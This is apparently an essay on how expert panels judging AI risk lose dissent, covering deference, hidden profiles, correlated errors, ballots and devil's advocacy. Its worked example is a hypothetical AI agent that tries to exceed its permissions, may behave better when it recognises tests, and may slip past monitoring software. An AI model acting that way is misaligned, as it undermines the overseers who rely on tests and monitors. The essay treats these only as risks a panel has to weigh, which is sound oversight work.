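Panels on AI risk often estimate probabilities, where the effect is easier to miss because nobody has to change sides. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* refers to a model that DeGroot proposed in 1974, in which people give fixed weights to one another's stated views. Suppose three panellists put the chance of a serious accident at 5%, 20% and 50%, an average of 25%. They see the figures and each moves halfway to the average, so their new estimates are 15%, 22.5% and 37.5%. The average hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything about accidents, but the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has halved.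 A reader would take the panel to be much closer to agreement.

If the panellist at 50% is the most famous person in the room and the others move halfway towards that figure instead, the estimates become 27.5%, 35% and 50%. Deference to one person's reputation has then raised the average by half, from 25% to 37.5%.

Exchanging estimates can also make the group's average more accurate. Suppose the right figure is 20%, and only the panellist at 50% moves, to 37.5%, because the others' estimates prompt a second look at the evidence. The average falls to about 21%, much closer to the right figure than before. The value of a narrower range depends on whether members have equal influence and whether those furthest from the truth move the most. For catastrophic risks nobody can check the second condition, so the reasons members give for moving matter more than the movement. Delphi's anonymity should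 reduce the influence of famous members, but members still see the group's figures.

Disagreement at the start gives some protection. Stasser and Titus expected this effect but didn't find it, and groups with two rival camps did no better than the others. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues did find it in a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006).

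### Objections disappear in the drafting

Suppose a panel on outside testing has held a good discussion, and the chair drafts the sentence "Outside testing can detect dangerous abilities before release". One member thinks that models may hide abilities from testers and asks for a paragraph on it. The deadline is close, so the chair offers to add "in most cases", and she accepts because the sentence no longer flatly contradicts her. A second member with the same doubt sees this concession and lets the matter go. A third who shares the doubt is travelling when the comment period ends, and the chair counts silence as assent. The published sentence doesn't mention that models may hide abilities, although three members think they may.

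Everyone in this example behaves reasonably. The panel starts from the chair's text, so an objector has to show why it should change, while its supporters don't have to do anything. The deadline makes adding two words more attractive than writing a new paragraph.

The evidence for this stage is mostly indirect. The FDA publishes transcripts, so researchers can compare what members said with how they voted. Outsiders can't do this for the drafting of the UN panel's report or the *International AI Safety Report*.

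Laboratory work suggests why members don't object. In a 2014 experiment summarised by Nicholson and colleagues, people exchanged information with a fictitious partner. They judged the partner more favourably, and themselves more competent, when the information confirmed their existing preferences. Such approval also led people to offer more information of the same kind. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* adds, from earlier research, that people hold back unusual ideas when they regard the others as experts, or when their reputations and careers are at stake. Both conditions are usually present on a scientific panel.

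The evidence is unclear on whether panel members withhold dissent for fear of losing funding, though this is a common suspicion. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* examines FDA committee members with financial ties to drug companies. Members with a conflict under the agency's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but those with one under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. The study covers votes, so it can't show what members leave out of a text, but it suggests that funding is an unreliable guide to an expert's opinion.

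The best-known theory of why groups suppress objections is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in the early 1970s. It holds that members value agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives properly. The theory is plausible, and people often treat it as established, but the tests of it have been fairly weak. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that most of them relied on ratings, made after the event, of how much dissent a group had. These studies generally found that better decisions went with more dissent. But someone who knows that a decision turned out badly, and believes that conformity causes bad decisions, will tend to remember conformity. The ratings also can't show whether the conformity or the poor decision-making came first.

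The theory's claim that a group's idea of its purpose affects its decisions has better support. Nicholson and colleagues cite direct evidence from an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), in which groups given a norm of critical thinking did better on a hidden profile task than groups given a norm of consensus. A chair who opens by saying that the panel must speak with one voice is also setting a norm.

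The FDA record suggests that strangers may find it harder to object than colleagues who know each other well. Committees whose members had more often served together discussed a wider range of subjects, and Newham and Midjord found that temporary members herded more than regular ones. This evidence counts somewhat against the common inference that friendly groups are the dangerous ones, but these are correlations, and a familiar group could still be blind to something.

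### What an observer can look for

Someone sitting in on a panel, or reading its papers later, can pick up most of these problems without knowing who is right.

The clearest sign that a group is only discussing common knowledge is that nobody seems to learn anything. Members nod at each point, and nobody asks "how do you know that?" or writes anything down. An observer can list the facts that come up and mark those that only one member knew beforehand. If almost none are marked, either the members all know the same things, in which case the panel is less diverse than its biographies suggest, or they aren't sharing what only they know. The observer can also record what happens after someone does mention such a fact. If the group says "interesting" and returns to the earlier subject, it hasn't used the fact.

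Herding is easier to see in the reasons members give than in their votes. Later speakers say "I agree with the previous speaker", and their explanations get shorter. The FDA sometimes reversed the voting order from one question to the next, which can help an observer detect herding. If the same people lead the majority whenever they speak first and join it whenever they speak last, their votes probably depend partly on the order.

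When panellists revise their estimates, their reasons help show whether the panel has lost dissent. A panellist who has changed their mind for a good reason can usually name it, such as a test result they hadn't seen. If several people move at once and nobody can say more than "I was a bit of an outlier", the range has narrowed for social reasons. A shift of the whole group towards its most senior member is equally suspect, even if that member is right.

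If the secretariat keeps successive drafts, they can show where dissent was lost. Often a general claim replaces a specific one, so that "models may hide abilities from testers" becomes "testing has limitations". Another sign is that a member argued a point at length in the meeting but didn't comment on the draft. The secretariat should also know how many members approved the final text by replying and how many by saying nothing. If it doesn't, the best remaining check is to ask those who objected in the meeting where a reader would find their objection in the report.

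## Choosing members who differ and recording their views first

A convener can prevent some of these losses before the panel first meets by appointing members who already disagree about the question and asking each to write down a view before hearing anyone else's. Most of the evidence for appointing members who disagree comes from one careful experiment.

### Groups that disagree at the start

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues wanted to know whether disagreement itself helps a group, or whether groups with varied opinions do better only because one of their members is more likely to be right. They asked groups of three students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad. Most groups were given a hidden profile, in which each student read only six points about each candidate, so that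 C seemed mediocre (three good, three bad) and the others seemed better (four good, two bad).

The students read their files alone, named a favourite and handed the files back. The experimenters then formed groups based on these choices, which let them control who disagreed with whom without changing the facts each group held. They told the groups that members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they required a unanimous decision.

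| How the group began | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had read the complete files | 19 | 19 (100%) |

The second row matters most because none of those groups had a member who was right. Disagreement made them work harder. Groups with any disagreement talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. Their members also learned almost twice as many new facts from one another. One group that began in agreement exchanged preferences and chose its candidate without mentioning any facts.

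The members who preferred C had no more information than their colleagues and couldn't prove their case alone. If the groups had followed the majority, or chosen in proportion to each candidate's support, C would have won at most a third of the time. But these members kept C in the discussion long enough for the others to contribute what they knew. The amount of disagreement made no difference to the result. Groups split two to one chose correctly 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members differed did so 43% of the time.

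The gap between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The experimenters also couldn't assign students to prefer C, so the students who did may have been better judges, which would explain part of the 62%. And a panel on AI risk has no complete file that would settle the question.

Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in their 1985 experiment. In some groups, two members read files that favoured one wrong candidate and the other two read files that favoured a different wrong candidate. Only 12% of these groups chose the right candidate, compared with 24% of groups in which all four files favoured the same wrong candidate. With 38 groups in all, that is about two successful groups against five.

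Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that two pairs of allies may influence each other less than a lone dissenter influences a majority. The other is that the files often failed to produce the intended opinions, and at most 15 of 57 groups had the mix of preferences that the design called for. The second explanation seems stronger, and conveners may likewise choose people whose backgrounds ought to make them disagree and find that they don't. But nobody has ruled out the first, and an AI panel with two established camps looks more like the 1985 groups than the later ones.

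Studies of working teams are less encouraging. *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, a meta-analysis of 268 samples, found a correlation of −0.09 between performance and task conflict (disagreement about the work itself), and −0.28 between performance and personal conflict. Task conflict did more harm in larger teams and where it tended to occur with personal conflict, but its effect varied widely and was positive in many settings. An earlier analysis, *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012), had found more favourable results for top management teams, but the larger one did not confirm them.

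These studies mostly measure how much conflict a team experiences, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured whether members held different views beforehand. A team that is failing for other reasons may also quarrel more. The findings therefore don't refute the experiment. But a convener who appoints people with differing views also needs a chair who can stop arguments from becoming personal, especially on a panel of 40 or 60 people.

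### Why more members don't cure shared error

Disagreement also helps when the convener just averages the estimates without any discussion. *Forecasting* (2020) describes an idea that Larrick and Soll called bracketing. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%. If one expert says 10% and another says 40%, they bracket the true value, and their average of 25% is off by 5 points, while the experts themselves are off by 15 on average. If they say 30% and 40%, both are too high, and their average is off by 15 points, the same as the experts' average error, so averaging doesn't help.

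More generally, suppose that n panellists make errors with the same variance, s², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the summed errors has n terms of s², one for each member, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each member paired with each other member. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

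s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

For nine members with independent errors this is s²/9, or 0.11s². With r = 0.2 it is 0.11s² + 0.18s² = 0.29s². For forty members with r = 0.5, perhaps because they trained at the same few places and read the same papers, it is 0.51s², so the larger panel is considerably less accurate than the smaller one. Adding more members would barely help, because the first term shrinks towards zero while the second rises towards 0.5s², and the total stays above 0.5s².

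Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives that smaller number as n/(1 + (n − 1) × r) for n sources with correlation r. By this formula, the nine members are worth about 3.5 independent ones and the forty just under 2. Twelve people whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1.

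The formula leaves out any error that the whole field shares. If every specialist overestimates a risk by ten points, the average will be ten points too high however the convener picks the panel. No one can calculate r for AI catastrophes, because there are no past outcomes to compare with the estimates. The convener can only look for signs of correlated error, such as members who once worked in the same team or who give the same source for their opinion. Adding AI models as extra judges does not solve the problem, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models.

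Members' individual quirks also affect a panel's decisions. Arbuzov describes two trials, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separately staffed committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other did not accept 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021.

### What the research on diversity measured

Conveners often choose people of different ages, nationalities and professions to get varied opinions. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. The average correlation with team performance was 0.014 for demographic diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity and 0.042 for job-related diversity, such as differences in function or length of service. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation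 in performance between teams.

The effects behind these averages range from clearly negative to clearly positive. Diversity was somewhat more closely associated with better results in research and development teams, where the correlation was 0.058, and cognitive and job-related diversity helped more when the work was complex, but these effects are still small. Classroom experiments don't seem much more encouraging, judging by *Strategically creating maximally heterogeneous lab groups did not improve group performance*, a study of an introductory biology course.

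A panel's membership still matters. The cognitive diversity that Wallrich and colleagues studied consisted mostly of differences in level of education and subject of degree. Two computer scientists may disagree sharply about AI risk even if they shared an office, and one of them may agree completely with an economist. Broad membership is also worth having for reasons other than accuracy. People in countries that will live with the results have a claim to be heard, and they may know about harms that people in California haven't come across.

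### Filling the seats

A more direct method is to choose members by their position on the disputed question. The convener writes the question down, reads enough of the literature to list the main answers and the reasons for them, and asks candidates for their answers when they apply. The convener can then fill the seats from across the range of answers. Two members for each main position are safer than one, because a lone member may be absent or give way. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups of three, a single supporter of the right answer was often enough for the group to succeed, but in the 1985 study every successful group of four had at least two.

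*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) includes a model of experts who fall into polarised camps. Other things being equal, the group's error falls when there are more camps and when members of the same camp share less error. This is a reason to look for a third position, and for people who reached the same position by different routes. Two members who both fear loss of control, one because of laboratory tests and the other because of experience with industrial accidents, add more to a panel than two who fear it because they read the same book.

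The main drawback of sampling by position is that the panel no longer represents the field. Suppose that 90% of specialists put a risk at 5% and the other 10% put it at 50%. The average for the field is 9.5%, but a panel with equal numbers from each camp would average 27.5%. Such a panel is well suited to finding out why the camps differ, but not to estimating what specialists think. The convener should publish how they allocated the seats, so that nobody takes a five-to-four split on the panel as evidence of a similar split in the field. Candidates may also exaggerate their views to get a seat, which is a reason to compare their answers with what they have published.

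A standing panel that helps choose its own successors can lose its balance. Arbuzov modelled a twelve-person team with a seven-to-five majority that hires its own replacements. On average, seven of every twelve people who leave belong to the majority. If members even slightly prefer candidates from their own group, the majority can win more than seven of every twelve new places and grow. Giving both groups equal seats on the hiring panel removes this advantage. The result comes from a simulation, but a panel on AI could easily adopt the rule when it nominates new members.

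The UN panel's limit of two members per country prevents any government from dominating it, and the EU's range of one to three gives small states a seat. But nationality is a poor guide to opinion, since experts from forty countries may have learned the subject at the same few universities. A limit also affects the United States and China most, because the companies that build the leading models are concentrated there. How much a national quota restricts the choice of members depends largely on the number of applicants. The UN had about 65 for each seat, so it could have met its quota and still chosen people who disagreed. If a small EU country has only one suitable candidate, the Commission has no such choice.

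Conflict-of-interest rules that exclude company employees, like the EU panel's, also exclude knowledge that few outsiders have, such as which safety tests a company dropped or how often its agents ignore instructions in internal use. An excluded employee might have been the only member to argue for the right answer. But employees have obvious reasons to play down some risks, and several from one company will probably share the same errors. A sensible compromise is to treat insiders as witnesses who submit written evidence and answer the panel's questions but don't vote or draft. If the convener appoints them as members, the secretariat can record their first estimates separately and check whether they differ from everyone else's.

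### The first ballot

Once the panel is chosen, the convener should record each member's views before the members talk to each other. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a 2011 experiment which found that social influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. The convener collects these views with a first ballot, a short form on which each member privately gives a judgement and the reasons for it.

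The ballot begins with a question precise enough that members can't answer different versions of it. "Will AI cause a serious incident soon?" is useless. A better version is:

*What is the chance that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, an AI agent acting outside its operator's instructions will interrupt electricity, water, hospital care or payments for at least 100,000 people for at least 24 hours, according to a finding that a national authority publishes by the end of 2030?*

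This wording specifies the event, the threshold, the period and the body that decides. The last clause allows time for an investigation but excludes incidents that an authority keeps secret. Before sending the question out, the secretariat can invent three borderline cases, such as a 20-hour blackout or an AI agent following a criminal's instructions, and ask two outsiders whether each would count. If the outsiders disagree, the wording needs more work.

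Members give a single probability and then a range. The form has to define the range, because people interpret it differently. One workable definition is the lowest and highest figures that the member thinks a well-informed colleague could reasonably defend. Members then list their two or three main reasons, including the best one against their own estimate. They also add any relevant fact that colleagues may not know, because discussions tend to miss such facts.

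For the final item, each member states what would change their mind, and by how much. The answer must be specific enough to help the panel decide which research is worth funding, such as "If outside testers spent six months trying to make agents break out of a realistic network and failed, I would go from 60% to 25%." "More evidence" isn't an acceptable answer. It is also useful for the chair to know if a member can't think of anything.

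With little extra effort, the secretariat can ask members a few days later to assume that their first answer was wrong, think about why, and estimate again. Averaging one person's two estimates improves accuracy less than averaging two people's, but the gain is larger if the person starts from a different premise the second time. The secretariat should keep both estimates.

Nobody, including the chair, should see any ballot until all of them are in. The secretariat dates each ballot and stores it unchanged, under a code number if members worry about their reputations. Groups do better when they exchange facts before preferences, so the secretariat first circulates the reasons and little-known facts, without names or figures. It releases the estimates after the panel has discussed this material. The chair can say at the start that the estimates differ widely, so that dissenters know they aren't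 alone. Writing a number down may make some people more stubborn about defending it. Keeping the ballots private and telling members that the panel expects them to revise their estimates should both reduce this.

### Nine ballots

Suppose a panel of nine answers the question above with estimates of 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 60% and 70%. Four of the ballots might look like this, with members numbered from lowest estimate to highest.

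| Member | Estimate | Range | Main reason | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1–4% | Hospitals and power companies can switch to manual control within hours | A day-long failure in which manual control did not work |
| 4 | 10% | 8–13% | Large software failures are rare, and AI adds somewhat to the rate | A clear rise in outages at companies that use agents |
| 5 | 10% | 1–40% | There is no relevant record, so any figure is close to a guess | Almost any good data from realistic tests |
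| 9 | 70% | 50–85% | Agents already get out of test environments, and companies keep giving them more access | Two years in which no agent did so |

Members 4 and 5 gave the same figure, but member 4 is confident in it, while member 5 would revise it substantially after one good study. Listing the estimates without ranges would make the two members appear to agree.

None of the nine estimates falls between 20% and 60%. The secretariat should first check whether members interpreted the question differently. It can ask members 8 and 9 whether they would count, for example, an outage that a human attacker caused with an agent's help. If they would, some of the difference comes from the wording, and they should answer again.

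If the gap remains, the seven-to-two majority may be much weaker evidence than it looks. If the errors of the seven lower members have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent judges. With the same correlation, the two higher members count as 2/1.5, or about 1.3. The reasons on the ballots are the best available guide to whether the members of the majority reached their estimates separately.

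## Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry: procedures and experiments

When the panel debates after the ballots are in, the chair can wait for objections or assign some members to raise them. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry are the two best-studied ways to assign this role, and researchers have compared them since the 1970s. The results give a chair good reason to use one of these methods when a panel agrees too easily. They also suggest that a member who really disagrees improves a discussion more than one assigned to disagree.

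### Where the methods come from

A company's planners usually give the board a forecast and a recommendation, often without stating their assumptions, such as that a competitor will hold its prices. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) argued that a good planning technique should expose these assumptions so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest new, more relevant ones. Mason thought existing techniques often failed to do this, so he developed one that sets two opposed plans against each other and tried it in corporate planning.

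According to *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992), Mason was applying work by the systems theorist C. West Churchman, who had adapted Hegel's account of the clash between thesis and antithesis. *Assumptional Analysis* (1979) later made the approach more practical by setting out a procedure for uncovering a plan's key assumptions, analysing their effect and challenging them.

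Both methods expose assumptions, but only dialectical inquiry obliges somebody to propose new ones, as Mason wanted.

### Devil's advocacy, step by step

Suppose a company asks the nine-member panel whether its safety evidence justifies releasing a new AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on customers' computers by itself. In 4,000 test runs the agent tried to exceed its permissions twice, and the company's monitoring software caught both attempts. Most members lean towards release. The panel could proceed as follows:

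1. Two members write a proposal of about two pages. It contains the recommendation (release, with monitoring), the evidence, and a numbered list of the assumptions it depends on.
2. The chair appoints two other members as critics. They get the complete file, the right to question the company and at least a week.
3. The critics write a memo that takes the assumptions one by one and explains what could be wrong with each and how much it would matter.
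4. The proposers answer every objection in writing. They change the proposal, rebut the objection with evidence or accept that it remains open.
5. The other five members receive the proposal, the memo and the replies together, and then question both pairs at a meeting.
6. All nine vote on the revised proposal at the same moment and fill in a second ballot. The chair attaches the open objections to the advice.

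The critics might first argue that catching both of two attempts in the test shows very little about how well the monitoring software works, because software that caught only half of all attempts would do the same a quarter of the time. They might then point out that if customers start ten million runs a day and the agent misbehaves as often as it did in testing, it will make 5,000 attempts a day, and software that catches half of them will miss 2,500.

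The proposers can't rebut this objection with the evidence they have, but they can add a release condition that addresses it. Software that caught only 95% of attempts would have less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), so the revised proposal could require the company to provoke at least 59 varied attempts and catch them all before release. The critics have then changed the advice without proposing a plan of their own.

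The University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach* describes a lighter version, in which a single critic looks for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies in an administrator's plan. The critic then writes a report or confronts the administrator in front of the decision-makers. A live confrontation is quicker, but it favours the better debater, and few people can do the arithmetic about the monitoring software while debating.

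### Dialectical inquiry, step by step

For the same question, dialectical inquiry needs two full teams, so the chair divides the other eight members into subgroups of four. Subgroup A writes down its assumptions and then the recommendation that follows from them. Subgroup B replaces each of A's assumptions with a plausible opposite, then designs the plan that would make sense if those opposites were true.

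The word "plausible" is important. "The tests are worthless" is the opposite of "the tests are realistic", but it gives the panel nothing to examine. A more useful list would look like this:

| Subgroup A assumes | Subgroup B assumes | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will behave with customers as it did in tests | The agent recognises many tests and behaves better in them | Its behaviour in obvious tests compared with copies of real customer sessions |
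| The software will catch nearly every attempt | Two catches show very little, and later attempts will be harder to spot | At least 59 varied attempts without a miss |
| The company can withdraw the agent quickly | Customers will build it into systems they can't switch off within a day | A withdrawal drill with several large customers |

A recommends a general release with monitoring, based on its assumptions. B recommends a release to 200 customers, with no access to payments or industrial controls, and a second review after three months.

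Each subgroup presents its case to the other. The whole panel then goes through the assumptions row by row before anybody defends a plan. For each row, it accepts one version, writes a better one or marks it as open. Finally, all nine members write a new recommendation based on the accepted assumptions. They might agree on B's limited release, followed by A's general release once the company has passed the detection test and the withdrawal drill.

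Dialectical inquiry takes roughly twice as much drafting as devil's advocacy. The University of Udine's guide describes it as more balanced, because a devil's advocate tends to stress the negative. Chanin and Simko doubted that many companies would find people willing to contradict a plan completely, as the method requires. A panel on AI risk should have less trouble finding them. In the example panel, the two members who put the chance of a serious incident at 60% and 70% would fit naturally in subgroup B.

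### What the strategy experiments found

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) reports the comparison that later researchers most often copied or disputed. Groups of business students analyzed a written case about a company using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or discussion until they reached consensus. Judges rated the assumptions and recommendations of the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups higher than those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to continue working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

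Three years later Schweiger and colleagues repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning. Both methods again led to better decisions than consensus, but this time the two methods did equally well. Managers in the conflict groups reported reconsidering their own assumptions more, but they accepted the group's decision less. With practice, groups using any of the three approaches made better decisions in less time. A panel that plans to use either method on an important question should therefore try it on a small one first.

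The lower acceptance is a practical problem if every member has to sign the report, but it doesn't necessarily mean the advice is flawed. People who have heard good objections to a decision should be less sure of it than people who have heard none.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with its members' individual work. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member. Consensus groups did not, so it isn't clear that their discussion added anything.

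Other experiments gave conflicting results about which method is better. In Chanin and Simko's business game, dialectical inquiry outperformed both devil's advocacy and consensus on the spending measures, and the participants found the debates "exhilarating". But only four groups of students and two groups of managers used each approach. Simko's dissertation used the same kind of game with undergraduates, graduate students and managers, and dialectical inquiry again outperformed consensus.

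The results for professional planners were quite different. Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 planners from United Way, an American charity network, to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions, and each planner wrote a report on the same case. In general, the dialectical inquiry reports were worse than the others. The devil's advocacy reports reflected a more appropriate degree of risk. With about eight planners in each condition, one or two weak writers could have affected the result.

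Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also favoured devil's advocacy, as groups using it considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than dialectical inquiry groups. Groups that met by computer considered more alternatives and were more satisfied with the process than groups that met in person, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree. This is relevant to a panel that meets mostly online.

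Results also depend on the group's members. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, sorted people by "cognitive complexity", roughly how many distinct considerations they weigh in a problem, and formed 25 groups of people with similar complexity. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. In low-complexity groups, it also led to worse recommendations and less equal participation. Experts on an AI panel probably aren't low in general complexity, but one who is new to the subject may have much the same difficulty, seeing that a criticism is serious but not knowing what to do about it.

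### What the comparisons were compared with

Some of the confusion comes from the baseline. Many experiments compare the two methods with the "expert approach," which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as basing a decision on the analyses and proposals of staff experts, with nobody assigned to oppose them. On a safety panel, the equivalent would be for the chair to circulate the company's safety report and ask for a vote.

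Schwenk pooled the experiments in two meta-analyses. In the first, *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), Schwenk tried to settle the dispute over which method was better, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review that had discussed the same studies without combining their numbers. The second, in 1990, found that devil's advocacy beat the expert approach but did not find the same advantage for dialectical inquiry.

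This is good evidence that a panel shouldn't accept a company's safety report without assigning someone to argue against it, but weaker evidence that a devil's advocate will improve a panel whose members already argue with each other. The experiments with consensus groups are more relevant to that question, and in them dialectical inquiry did at least as well as devil's advocacy.

Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, made the more basic objection that the laboratory tasks had biased the earlier findings. Many of those studies used multiple-cue probability learning, a task in which participants repeatedly use a few numbers to predict another. For example, an experimenter might give three indicators for a company and ask participants to predict next year's sales. One adviser recommends relying mainly on the first indicator,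 and a critic disputes the advice.

In such a task the experimenter has already decided which indicators are available and what counts as a right answer. Participants can learn to weight the indicators better, but they can't discover that the plan rests on a bad assumption about the world, which is what Mason wanted the debate to reveal. In the monitoring software example, the useful criticism was that the company had asked the wrong question, and reweighting its two test results would not have shown this.

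Schweiger and Finger also found signs that the order in which people received the material could affect the results. If readers see the plan first and the criticism last, an apparent difference between methods may be due to the order. This is one reason to give the other five members all the documents together. The chair can also vary which side speaks first from one assumption to the next.

The experiments also differed in whether participants argued in groups or only read the opposing arguments or watched them on video. Fjermestad found that this affected the results, and that the case studies and field studies supported dialectical inquiry while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. One explanation is that managers in a real company have assumptions of their own to expose, while students reading about an invented company have very few. But case studies usually have no comparison group,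 so the benefits they report could have come from any process that made senior people spend two days on one problem. Fjermestad also notes that the field studies clearly involved leaders, and the experiments did not.

On present evidence, I would not tell a convener that dialectical inquiry is generally better than devil's advocacy. It takes more work, and it produced better assumptions in a 1986 study but not in a 1989 one. The main reason to choose it is that the panel needs a second plan.

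### Assigned and genuine dissent

In these experiments, researchers told people which side to argue. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth wanted to know whether it matters that critics believe what they say.

The first of two studies in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed. The advocate mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held, which psychologists call bolstering. This is the opposite of what a chair wants, because the panel becomes more confident without having considered anything new.

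Participants in that study didn't know what the advocate really thought, so they might have dismissed the arguments as a performance. The second study therefore used three kinds of advocate: one whom participants knew to hold the assigned position, one whom they knew not to hold it, and one whose real view they didn't know. A genuine minority led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did.

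So even an advocate who believed the argument did worse than a dissenter without the title. If the ballots show that a member opposes release, the study suggests that the chair should not appoint that member as devil's advocate. The appointment allows colleagues to treat a sincere objection as part of the procedure. The member should argue in their own name, and the chair should say that the panel has a real disagreement.

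Nemeth's explanation, given in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, and that they are challenged less by the information than by meeting a person who believes something very different. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth also claims that dissent broadens the majority's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. An experiment on initial disagreement by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues is consistent with this claim, since groups in which nobody was right still did better if their members disagreed.

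Nemeth's second study counted and rated solutions but didn't test whether groups reached correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied how groups search for evidence. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Half the conditions also used a devil's advocate. They then examined whether the groups mainly looked for information that supported the option they preferred. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

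That is probably the most relevant result for a panel on AI, because the participants were working adults and because a panel's findings depend largely on what it asks the company for. A panel that already expects to approve a release may request the tests the agent passed and forget to ask which tests the company abandoned.

Assigned dissent can still be useful. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, the 2013 study of advocacy in teams, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions when members held different facts, but also had more personal conflict. The studies are compatible if a devil's advocate is better than no critic but worse than someone who sincerely disagrees.

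Nemeth gives an example of devil's advocacy done well when nobody disagrees. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital has decided to buy a stock, it requires a memo arguing that the decision is wrong. The writer spends several days on the memo and has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to genuine dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. It is only one firm's practice, but a panel could easily copy the time and the questioning.

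Chanin and Simko proposed a variant in which each subgroup writes its own plan and then argues for the other's. When Simko tested it, groups that swapped plans performed about as well as those using ordinary dialectical inquiry, and their members perceived significantly less conflict. Nemeth's results suggest a drawback, since members who swap argue for a plan they may not believe in. A panel could get some of the benefits of both approaches if each subgroup defended its own plan first and swapped only for a second round.

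### Language models as dissenters

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research finding that assigned devil's advocates struggle to argue points they don't believe, and that their arguments become superficial or unpersuasive. It also notes that always being the antagonist strains a team member's relationships. Researchers have therefore tried giving the role to a large language model. An early system of this type improved decisions on risk-prediction tasks under some conditions.

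Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus depended on the seniors. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and another in which a model posted a counterargument after every eight messages. With the model, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was higher for both the process (5.55 versus 5.10) and the outcome (5.89 versus 5.31). Members also felt slightly safer speaking up (5.65 versus 5.38), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether decisions improved.

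In the next experiment, reported in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried to use the model to protect the junior. They put 96 people in 24 groups of the same kind. In some groups the model only produced its own counterarguments. In others the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own, so the seniors couldn't tell that a colleague disagreed.

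| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

The private channel made things worse for the juniors it was meant to help. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors saw their own arguments ignored in the same way, and some also found it tiring to wait for the model's next turn. The group's final decision matched the seniors' preference in about 80% of cases.

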